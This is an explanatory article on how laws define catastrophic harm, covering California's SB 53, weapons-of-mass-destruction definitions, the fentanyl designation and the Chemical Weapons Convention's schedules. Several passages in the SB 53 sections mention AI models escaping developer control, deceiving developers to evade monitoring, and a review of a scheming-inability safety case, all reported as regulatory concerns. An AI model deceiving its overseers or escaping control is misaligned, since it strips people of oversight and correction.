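# Legal definitions of catastrophic AI harm

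## What a legal definition of catastrophic harm contains

A legal definition of catastrophic AI harm distinguishes the worst outcomes of artificial intelligence from ordinary accidents and abuses, and attaches special duties to them. It may appear in a statute, regulation or company policy, and it specifies what kind of damage counts, how much is required, and how closely an AI model must be connected with it. In September 2025, California enacted one of the first laws with such a definition, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). It requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish information about them and report certain incidents to the state. The largest of these developers must also publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The European Union's AI Act covers some of the same risks under the name "systemic risk".

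Treaties and statutes on weapons of mass destruction, chemical arms, nuclear accidents and failing banks had to draw a comparable line long before AI. Drafters of AI law face the same problem with unusually little experience to go on. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. In its account, California still has to decide which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. An event outside the definition does not have to be reported, so its wording also affects what officials will know when they revise the definition.

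### The parts

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) contains nearly every part a drafter has to settle.

A legal definition of catastrophic harm first specifies which kinds of harm count. SB 53 counts the "death of, or serious injury to" people, and damage to property. It leaves out lost rights, political upheaval and environmental damage to things nobody owns. A separate clause excludes falls in share prices. The Act does not define "serious injury", so whether a psychiatric illness qualifies will be unclear until a court rules.

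The next element is the harm threshold, which is death or serious injury to "more than 50 people" or more than one billion dollars in property damage. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not meet the threshold, because the Act does not combine casualties with property damage. It does count deaths and serious injuries together, with equal weight.

SB 53 requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, so it need not be the sole or even the main cause. A stricter definition could require that the harm would not have happened but for the AI. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten real or adapted AI incidents and found that this stricter test breaks down when harm builds up over many conversations, because nobody can tell whether the harm would have happened without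 any one of them. SB 53 also narrows the causal link by listing the conduct through which the harm must come: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime committed without meaningful human supervision; or escape from the control of the developer or user. A model that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose of a drug would probably fall outside the list, no matter how many died.

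Under SB 53, whether harms can be added together across events and time depends on the words "arising from a single incident". The law does not define "incident", so a month of linked hacking attacks might count as one incident or a hundred. Gomez and colleagues object that the Act has no provision for adding related harms together. Their example is the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might rate as moderate on a severity scale, but together they might rate as severe or worse. (SB 53 would exclude the images anyway, because they are the wrong kind of harm.) The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on computer failures in finance, addresses the problem by requiring firms to group incidents that share a root cause.

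SB 53 defines the required likelihood as a "foreseeable and material risk" and gives no percentage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths equals 100 expected deaths and is worse than 60 certain deaths. Under SB 53, the 60 certain deaths plainly meet the threshold, but the 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths meets it only if a court considers 1 percent "material".

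Exclusions narrow the definition. SB 53 exempts risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exemption rests on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a library book already explains the method, the model's repetition of it doesn't count. A separate exclusion, unrelated to marginal risk, covers lawful activity of the federal government, however great the danger.

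A scope threshold determines which models and firms the law covers. In SB 53, a "frontier model" is one whose training took "greater than 10^26" arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both figures are fairly easy for a regulator to measure and serve as proxies for danger. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they are meant to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks while sparing smaller companies.

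Last, somebody has to apply the definition and keep it current. Under SB 53, the developer applies it first. Its published plan must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and a judge then interprets the definition anew. The duty to keep the definition current is weaker. A state department must "make recommendations" each year about a few of the terms, but the Legislature can ignore them.

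### How far the word stretches

The size of the harm varies more between authors than any other part of the definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities", or severe disruption of the global order. It treats existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. California's threshold is tens of thousands of times lower than several million deaths, and the real gap is even wider because California counts injured people as well as deaths.

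*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at no less than dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which it says matches both California's SB 53 and the top tier of China's national plan for natural disaster relief.

The labels are also inconsistent, so harm that counts as catastrophic under one definition can be too small to count as severe under another. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that relied on the term "severe harm" without defining it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts that the outside reviewers had to come up with their own definition. They consulted a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, on which "severe" means 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of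 pounds in losses, and settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or a billion in economic damage. An accident that seriously injured 60 people would therefore be large enough to count as catastrophic in California but far too small to count as severe on the British scale.

Some of this variation is harmless because the definitions serve different purposes. Chin is classifying threats for study, so a high threshold isn't a problem. A legislator who wants early warning needs a threshold lower than millions of deaths.

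### What the definition is for

A definition of catastrophic harm can determine whom a law covers, trigger a report, establish liability for damage, or form the basis of a crime or a ban. These uses call for different thresholds.

A rule about which companies a law covers should, above all, let a company tell whether it is covered. SB 53 directs the department that reviews its scope terms to consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders could check. A crude numerical threshold meets both criteria well.

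A reporting trigger works best when it is low and early, since a false alarm leads to little more than some paperwork. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI reporting laws mostly require a report only after confirmed harm, which the developer may never see. If a thief copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, the developer knows about the theft at once but may never learn what the thief did next. Yet SB 53 makes the theft reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. One category is reportable without any injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception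 occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines its terms a second time, more broadly, in the chapter protecting employees who report dangers. That chapter covers a frontier developer's "foundation models" (broadly trained, general-purpose models) of any size. It also counts theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. Gomez and colleagues quote this wider wording when they criticise the Act's reporting trigger. The wording that binds developers is narrower, so if anything they understate the problem.

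A definition needs more precise causal language for assigning liability than for a reporting form, because a court has to trace the damage back to the model before deciding who pays. The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed before SB 53, drew criticism for creating new liability for AI-induced harms.

When a law lets the government ban a model, a high harm threshold limits the government's power. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that reused the figures from California's SB 53. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The figures that determine what a company must plan for and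 report under SB 53 would, in the draft, restrict when officials could act, and the word "imminent" would restrict them further. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

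### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, or bright line, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between them in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content in advance, while standards usually cost more to use, because drivers have to guess what "reasonable" means and judges have to decide it afterwards.

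If a rule costs R more to write than a standard, and the standard costs s more to interpret on each of n occasions, the rule is cheaper overall when n × s is greater than R. Speed limits are worth setting because millions of people drive every day.

Developers use the definition more than courts do. They have to consider it for each new frontier model, and the large ones must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. This frequent use favours a rule. Court use alone would seem to favour a standard, because catastrophes are rare and a court might apply the definition once in a generation. Kaplow's other consideration also favours a rule. People are more likely to comply when they can easily find out beforehand what the law requires, whereas a standard gets its content only after they have acted, which here could mean after a catastrophe.

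Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A tax code is a complicated rule, and "drive carefully" is a simple standard. SB 53 uses both forms in one sentence. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are rules, while "materially contribute" and "expert-level assistance" are standards, so a developer who knows the thresholds can still be unsure whether the law applies.

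Bright-line rules are clear, but they misclassify some cases. A minimum driving age of 16 is over-inclusive because it keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about reckless 40-year-olds. Moving the age up or down reduces one error but increases the other. California's legislators acknowledged a similar trade-off in SB 53's findings, which state a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies but concede that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk as well. Some kind of gap appeared within a year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hacking incident of July 2026.

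### Gaming and drift

Gaming a definition means arranging one's conduct to fall outside it without reducing the danger. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 to hide may deposit $9,000 on each of two days. Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. SB 53 has some similar safeguards. It counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's revenue, so a developer can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving a model into a small subsidiary. It also counts the computing operations used in later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the training threshold by splitting training into two stages that each fall below it. SB 53 has no similar safeguard for the term "single incident", which gives a company with a string of related accidents a strong incentive to describe them as separate.

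Drift does not require such effort from the companies. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) defines drift as what happens when people deliberately keep a policy the same while changing circumstances alter its effects. Its example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress acts. The paper contrasts drift with conversion, in which someone redirects a law to a new purpose. For example, corporations persuaded federal courts to apply the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, to labour unions.

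*Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) separates policy drift that comes from fixed numbers from drift that comes from fixed categories. For example, in 1934 Congress put a $200 tax on machine guns and similar weapons. That was worth more than $4,000 in today's money and was enough to deter most buyers, but the tax was still $200 almost ninety years later. An example of a fixed category is that American unemployment benefits go to employees and not to independent contractors, so the growth of app-based driving has shrunk the safety net without a vote.

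The scope of SB 53 can drift in both directions. Its billion-dollar damage threshold isn't indexed to inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, they will double in about 24 years, and an event that does half as much damage in real terms will then count as a catastrophe. Inflation therefore widens the law's scope, whereas it weakens a fixed minimum wage. It doesn't affect the law's 50-person threshold. The "frontier model" category could become too narrow if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, because dangerous models could then fall outside it.

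SB 53's annual review covers only the terms that set the law's scope, which are "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". No official has a duty to revisit the thresholds of 50 people and one billion dollars. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Proposed amendments to SB 1047 would have given a new state agency similar power over which models that bill covered, starting in 2027. Under the enacted law, any change to the definition requires a new statute. Courts are unlikely to fill this gap. *Litigating Policy Drift* finds that laws that haven't been updated tend to survive legal challenges, partly because plaintiffs struggle to show an injury and judges prefer clear-cut rules.

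## Weapons of mass destruction: one phrase, more than fifty definitions

SB 53's list of dangerous conduct begins with helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Governments have grouped such weapons together as "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) since the 1940s. The best-known definition dates from 1948. Nobody has amended it, but officials have written many others to use alongside it or in its place. W. Seth Carus, a weapons specialist at the US National Defense University, found more than 50 in his survey *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012). Some cover only weapons that could kill a great many people, while the definition in the main American criminal statute includes hand grenades.

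### A line between two commissions

The phrase is slightly older than the atomic bomb. Cosmo Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, used it in 1937, when the bombing of cities from the air was a new horror. It entered diplomacy in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, in a joint declaration by the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada. They wanted the new United Nations to rid national armouries of atomic weapons and of "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", but they didn't list the other weapons.

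At first, nobody had to define the phrase. In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission and gave it the declaration's task in the same words. A year later it added a Commission for Conventional Armaments to deal with everything else, and diplomats then needed to know which commission should discuss weapons such as nerve gas.

At its 13th meeting, on 12 August 1948, the newer commission resolved that its jurisdiction covered all armaments except atomic weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and it defined the excluded weapons. The resolution is collected in the United Nations' *Commission for Conventional Armaments* (1948). The definition, restated in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "comparable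 in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list.

The named weapons qualify however little harm they can do. A single mustard gas shell counts even if it could kill only a handful of soldiers, while a thousand tons of ordinary bombs do not. Unnamed weapons qualify by their effect, but only if they are developed after 1948. In one night in March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. Incendiary bombs still counted as conventional weapons because they were neither on the list nor new.

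The clause on future weapons also sets an unclear standard. A new weapon may be compared with the atomic bomb or with any other weapon on the list, which ranges from bombs that can destroy a city to canisters of gas. The commission did not name anyone to decide whether a new weapon qualified. These gaps mattered little in 1948, because a mistake would only have meant that the wrong group of diplomats discussed the weapon.

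Nine of the commission's eleven members voted for the resolution. The Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine, which had its own UN seat, voted against it because they objected to any line between conventional arms and weapons of mass destruction. The United Nations' *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), a record of a General Assembly committee debate that October, records the Ukrainian delegate's attack on this "artificial distinction". The objection suited Soviet interests. The Soviet Union had a huge army and, until August 1949, no atomic bomb, so it wanted governments to ban the bomb and cut their other arms in a single agreement. With two commissions, the United States could negotiate over the Soviet army in one without discussing its own bomb there.

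The UN dissolved both commissions in 1952 without a treaty, but diplomats kept using the phrase. They put it into later agreements, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, without defining it. In 1977 the General Assembly accepted the 1948 wording while debating a Soviet proposal to ban new types of WMD. By then diplomats were treating that wording, originally a note on how to divide committee work, as the general meaning of the phrase. Hacker and colleagues call this kind of change conversion.

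### Six families

Carus sorted the definitions he found into six families:

1. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A letter laced with ricin, a plant poison, would count even if it could kill only the person who opened it.
2. CBRN weapons. This adds the "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with an ordinary explosive.
3. CBRN weapons and high explosives. This adds the car bomb and the artillery shell.
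4. CBRN weapons capable of causing mass destruction or mass casualties. The ricin letter drops out.
5. Any weapon that kills or destroys on a large scale, whatever its kind. An airliner flown into a skyscraper could count.
6. Weapons of mass destruction "or effect". These may include a cyberattack that causes huge disruption and kills nobody.

Carus argued that the phrase is nonetheless clear to people who know its history, because the 1948 definition has decades of diplomatic practice behind it. But Lord Butler's team, which reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's weapons for the British government in 2004, sympathised with the complaint that people had come to use the phrase in so many ways that it confused readers more than it enlightened them.

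The two views are compatible if they concern different readers, since a diplomat drafting a treaty probably knows the 1948 text and somebody reading about Iraq in a newspaper probably doesn't. But that makes Carus's argument less useful to drafters, because most laws also have to be clear to people who have never seen their drafting history.

Politicians added to the confusion by using the phrase so often. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) describes how an obscure technical term among security analysts became a political label that carried moral condemnation. The phrase appeared 31 times in President Clinton's 1998 national security strategy and 24 times in President Bush's 2002 strategy. Enemark also quotes a commission set up by Congress, which forecast in 2008 that terrorists would more likely than not use a WMD somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

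Whether the forecast came true depends on the definition of WMD. Under the American criminal statute, it came true when two home-made bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, eight months before the forecast's deadline. Almost any other terrorist bombing would also have fulfilled it under that statute. Neither Boston bomb was a WMD under the 1948 definition, and the commission was mainly worried about biological and nuclear weapons.

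### High explosives at the Pentagon

In 1998, the US Defense Department adopted a definition of WMD that could include high explosives as well as CBRN weapons. This created a problem, because high explosives fill most of the bombs, shells and missiles that any army owns. The weapon still had to be capable of a high order of destruction, or of use in a way that would kill large numbers of people, but the department gave no figure for either, and enough ordinary bombs can do both.

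The wording had little practical effect until 2005, when the department gave the lead in combating WMD to Strategic Command, the headquarters chiefly known for controlling the country's nuclear forces. Combined with the department's own definition, the order would have put almost all US forces under Strategic Command, because nearly every combat unit either uses high explosives or trains to fight somebody who does. Nobody seems to have intended this, and the armed forces did not reorganise. But the order had turned a loose description into a rule about who commands whom, even though the description itself had not changed. Anthropic's draft federal bill ran a similar risk by reusing SB 53's figures for a new purpose.

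The department removed high explosives from its definition in 2009. Franklin (2019), in *The Interagency’s “WMD” Terminology Problem*, quotes the revised definition, which covers CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". It excludes separable means of delivery, so a nuclear warhead is a WMD but the missile that carries it is not. The change moved the Pentagon's definition into the fourth of Carus's families, which requires a weapon to be both of a certain kind and capable of a certain level of harm. The definition sets no number for "mass casualties", though other drafters have tried to set one.

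Franklin, an officer in the Maryland Army National Guard, compared this definition with the one in the criminal statute and objected that officials treat WMD, CBRN and CBRNE (CBRN plus explosives) as synonyms. Franklin thought this could hamper agencies that have to respond to an attack together and mislead the public about what the country's defences can do. For example, an FBI agent could correctly describe a pipe bomb as a WMD to an army officer whose definition excludes it.

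### Grenades and pressure cookers

The criminal definition comes from section 2332a of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in 1994. The section makes it a crime to use a WMD, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. It protects Americans abroad, US government property anywhere, and people and property inside the country if the offence has a link to interstate or foreign commerce. The sentence can be any number of years up to life, or the death penalty if somebody dies.

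Most of the definition resembles the 1948 list. It covers weapons designed or intended to kill or seriously injure with toxic chemicals, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, and weapons designed to release dangerous levels of radiation. But Congress also included "any destructive device", a term it borrowed from federal gun law. That term covers any explosive or incendiary bomb, any grenade or mine, and any missile with more than a quarter of an ounce (about seven grams) of explosive. It also covers most guns with a bore wider than half an inch, apart from certain shotguns.

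The section has no harm threshold. One intended victim is enough, and prosecutors can charge attempt even if the bomb fails to go off. They have therefore used the section for weapons of very different sizes. In 1997 a jury convicted Timothy McVeigh under it for the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Harroun, an American who had fought alongside rebels in Syria, with conspiring to use a WMD, in this case a rocket-propelled grenade. Harroun later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

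The Boston Marathon case is the best known. On 15 April 2013 the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two bombs made from pressure cookers near the finish line, killing three people and injuring more than 260. Tamerlan died during the manhunt. Within a week prosecutors charged Dzhokhar with using and conspiring to use a WMD, and they relied on the same section for several of the 30 counts in the later indictment. A jury convicted him on all 30 in 2015 and chose death on six, one of which was for using a WMD. An appeals court threw out the death sentences in 2020, and the Supreme Court restored them in 2022. (Insurers had to ask whether the bombing was terrorism under a different law.)

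Prosecutors could have sought the death penalty against Tsarnaev without the WMD charge. Their first complaint also accused him of destroying property with explosives and causing death, which carries the same maximum penalty. The broad WMD definition makes their case easier to prove. They can charge a plot before anyone has been hurt, and they don't have to show how many people the bomb might have killed, which experts could dispute for weeks. An overly broad definition also does fairly little harm in a criminal court, because a jury hears the facts of each case and a judge can give a short sentence for a small bomb.

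A definition this broad would not work for arms control. A government that signs a treaty banning a class of weapons must give up the whole class and may have to prove to inspectors that it has. No government would give up its grenades, so none would sign a treaty banning WMD as the criminal law defines them. Accusing a country of having WMD would also mean little, because every army has weapons that meet the criminal definition. Iraq's army had them in 2003, but the United States and its allies justified their invasion with claims about WMD in the narrower sense, and their search teams found no stockpiles of those.

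### Fentanyl

On 15 December 2025, President Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its "core precursor chemicals" as WMD in Executive Order 14367, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025).

In the order, Trump argues that illicit fentanyl is "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". He puts a lethal dose at two milligrams, so a kilogram would contain half a million lethal doses. He also says that hundreds of thousands of Americans have died from overdoses, that the trade pays for cartel violence, and that an organised enemy could use the drug in a large terror attack.

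The order defines illicit fentanyl as fentanyl that people make, distribute or hold for distribution in violation of the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law. A vial of fentanyl that a hospital keeps as a painkiller can therefore become a WMD once somebody steals it to sell. Anybody dealing in illicit fentanyl under this definition was already breaking drug law, so the effect of the designation depends on what legal consequences the WMD label carries.

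The wording on precursors is looser. It covers the core chemicals used to make fentanyl and its analogues (close chemical relatives), "such as Piperidone or other Piperidone-based substances". Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* suggests that the vagueness may be deliberate, because traffickers have long altered their formulas to escape lists of controlled chemicals. An open-ended description is harder to evade. But, as Brookings points out, it also leaves businesses and foreign governments unable to tell when they might be accused of enabling WMD terrorism. Read literally, the order covers the precursors of fentanyl's analogues but not the analogues themselves, such as carfentanil, which is about a hundred times as potent as fentanyl.

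The order changes less law than its title suggests. A president cannot amend a criminal statute, and Trump told agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". The order does not mention section 2332a, which requires a chemical weapon to be "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury". A drug dealer normally has no such intent, because he wants repeat business. A prosecutor who charged ordinary dealing as a WMD offence would have to persuade a court that the pills met this test. The Supreme Court observed in 2014 that it had never held that the government's reading of a criminal statute deserves deference. Someone who released fentanyl into a crowded station to kill people could have faced a WMD charge even before the order.

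Brookings reads the order's designation more broadly, as allowing WMD terrorism charges against members and sponsors of the two Mexican cartels that traffic most of the fentanyl. That seems too strong, at least for trafficking alone, since Brookings itself notes that possessing a WMD is not domestic terrorism unless the possessor intends to intimidate civilians or influence a government.

The order's direct effects are on government agencies. It directs the Attorney General to pursue trafficking cases and seek heavier sentences, and the State and Treasury departments to act against the assets of people and banks that support the trade. The Department of Homeland Security must use WMD intelligence to find smuggling networks, and the armed forces must add fentanyl to their directives on domestic chemical incidents.

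The label could matter most for another of the order's instructions, which tells the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, and the Attorney General to decide whether fentanyl warrants lending military resources to the Justice Department. American law generally keeps soldiers out of police work, but the statute cited in the order, 10 U.S.C. 282, allows military help in certain emergencies involving WMD. Human Rights Watch warned in *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) that the order could open the way to militarised law enforcement and abusive military action. The warning was plausible because, as Beck (2025) noted in *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*, US forces were already attacking boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs.

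Supporters of designating fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction start from the number of deaths. In the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), the agency's head called fentanyl a mass-casualty threat rather than a routine narcotics case. FDD's *Trump Signs Executive Order Designating Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that no bomb does what fentanyl is doing.

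Fentanyl's death toll is the sum of a vast number of separate sales and doses. The 1948 definition and the Pentagon's are about a weapon's destructive power. If total deaths over the years were enough, cigarettes would be a WMD. SB 53 rules out adding up separate deaths in this way by requiring a single incident. Trump's point about a terror attack fits the older definitions much better. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died.

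According to Brookings, the first Trump administration considered the idea but dropped it after the DEA and other agencies objected that they already had adequate tools. Federal law already set a sentence of 20 years to life for distributing fentanyl that kills someone. Activists, including some families of overdose victims, later lobbied both the Trump and Biden administrations.

Brookings also doubts that agencies can act on the label. WMD plots are very rare, so the FBI can treat each one as an emergency. Fentanyl dealing is so common that it already overwhelms the police, and investigators can't respond to every sale that way. Many dealers are users themselves, sometimes students who share contaminated drugs with friends. If they fear a WMD charge that carries the death penalty, they may not call an ambulance when a friend overdoses.

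The last objection is that the order's reasoning would also apply to nitazenes, another group of synthetic opioids, which are even more lethal than fentanyl and are spreading in Europe. Brookings warns that if governments keep adding potent drugs to the category, they may weaken controls on the nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons that the phrase was coined for, without controlling the drugs any better.

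## Chemical weapons: a general ban joined to lists of chemicals

Drafters who want to control chemicals can combine a list with an open-ended description like the one in the fentanyl order. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that countries began signing in 1993, uses both. Its ban on chemical weapons names no chemicals, while its three lists, called Schedules, name chemicals that governments must declare and let inspectors check. A chemical can be a chemical weapon even if it is on none of the lists.

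### The ban

Article II of the treaty, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities of the chemicals fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A shell designed to release such a chemical is also a chemical weapon, even when empty.

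Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, because it depends on what someone has the chemical for. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but the German army also used it as a poison gas at Ypres in 1915. A waterworks can legally keep tonnes of it, while an army that sets aside the same chlorine for filling bombs has a chemical weapon.

The drafters listed the permitted purposes. Governments may have toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful ends, for protection against chemical weapons, for military uses that don't rely on toxicity (such as rocket fuel), and for law enforcement. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out, the treaty does not spell out what "chemical weapons purposes" are. The ban covers every purpose that isn't permitted, including uses that nobody had thought of in 1993.

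The test of types and quantities matters because intentions are hard to prove. A government that keeps a nerve agent to test gas masks needs very little of it, so if inspectors find hundreds of tonnes, they don't have to prove what the government intended. The earlier Biological Weapons Convention already used this test. In its analysis of the chemical weapons treaty for the Senate, the US government describes that convention as banning germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification.

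Unlike SB 53, Article II has no harm threshold. Even an amount of a chemical that would only incapacitate one person for an hour can be a chemical weapon, whereas the 1948 UN definition covered only lethal chemical weapons.

### The lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what members should consider when they assign a chemical to a Schedule. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use that have been developed or used as weapons, or have a high potential for such use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have been or could be used as weapons, but that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War and now used to make plastics, is in Schedule 3. Members must take these criteria "into account", which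 leaves them room to disagree about where a chemical belongs.

The duties are heaviest for Schedule 1. A government that makes these chemicals must describe the facility to the OPCW, accept inspections and declare each year's planned work in advance. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a member may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on. The chemicals may be used only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, and a country's total for all these purposes cannot exceed one tonne.

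Quantity thresholds keep the paperwork manageable. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to declare them. The threshold for declaring a Schedule 2 chemical is one kilogram, 100 kilograms or one tonne a year, depending on the chemical. A plant must declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and it may also face routine inspections if it makes more than 200 tonnes.

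Without concentration thresholds for mixtures, a factory might have to declare a solvent because it contained a trace of a listed chemical. Members agreed that mixtures with 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical need no declaration, but they did not agree on limits for the more dangerous half of Schedule 2 until 2009, twelve years after the treaty came into force. Under a similar allowance in Article II, a plant that unavoidably makes a Schedule 1 chemical as a by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is at most 3 percent of its output and the plant is open to inspection.

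None of these figures limits the ban. A murderer with ten grams of nerve agent has a chemical weapon, although a laboratory with the same amount may have nothing to declare. The lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to their introduction, as reprinted in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). In Kaplow's terms, the ban is a standard and the lists are rules. The ban covers weapons the drafters did not foresee, while factory managers can use the lists to find out in advance what they must report.

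National legislators can narrow the general ban when they copy the treaty's definitions into law. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* repeats the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost in full, but defines a "toxic chemical" as a scheduled one. On its face, that turns the general ban into a ban on listed chemicals.

### Adding the Novichoks

Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) but did not try to list them. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon to other countries. A former Soviet chemist published their chemical structures in a book about a decade before the first attack outside Russia. The OPCW's scientific advisers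 looked into the subject in 2011 but had no data to confirm the reports.

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison, and died in July. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility.

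The Novichok used in the attack was not on any of the Schedules, but Britain still called the attack a use of chemical weapons because assassination is not a permitted purpose. The omission did leave a gap in monitoring, since no government had a specific duty to declare a laboratory that made Novichoks, and the OPCW could not routinely inspect one.

To close the gap, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018, and Russia submitted a rival one at the end of November. The proposals differed mainly in breadth. The joint proposal covered two broadly defined families of chemicals. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) estimates that these families contained some 300 billion possible structures, even before counting certain variants. Russia's proposal covered only seven chemicals in those families, but it also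 included three other groups, one of them made up of compounds that the United States had researched as weapons during the Cold War.

Russia objected that the joint proposal would cover chemicals of fairly low toxicity and might still miss some dangerous ones. Both objections could be right, but the second is more serious, because a weapons programme could exploit a gap in the list, whereas listing a harmless chemical that nobody makes has almost no downside.

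How the dispute ended depended a good deal on the procedure. An ordinary amendment to the treaty, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, requires a special conference, the votes of a majority of all members, no votes against, and ratification by every country that voted in favour. A single opponent can kill it. Changes to the Schedules follow a simpler path:

1. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days.
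2. The Executive Council, on which 41 members sit, makes a recommendation within 90 days.
3. If no member objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands.
4. If a member does object, the next annual conference decides.
5. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, without ratification.

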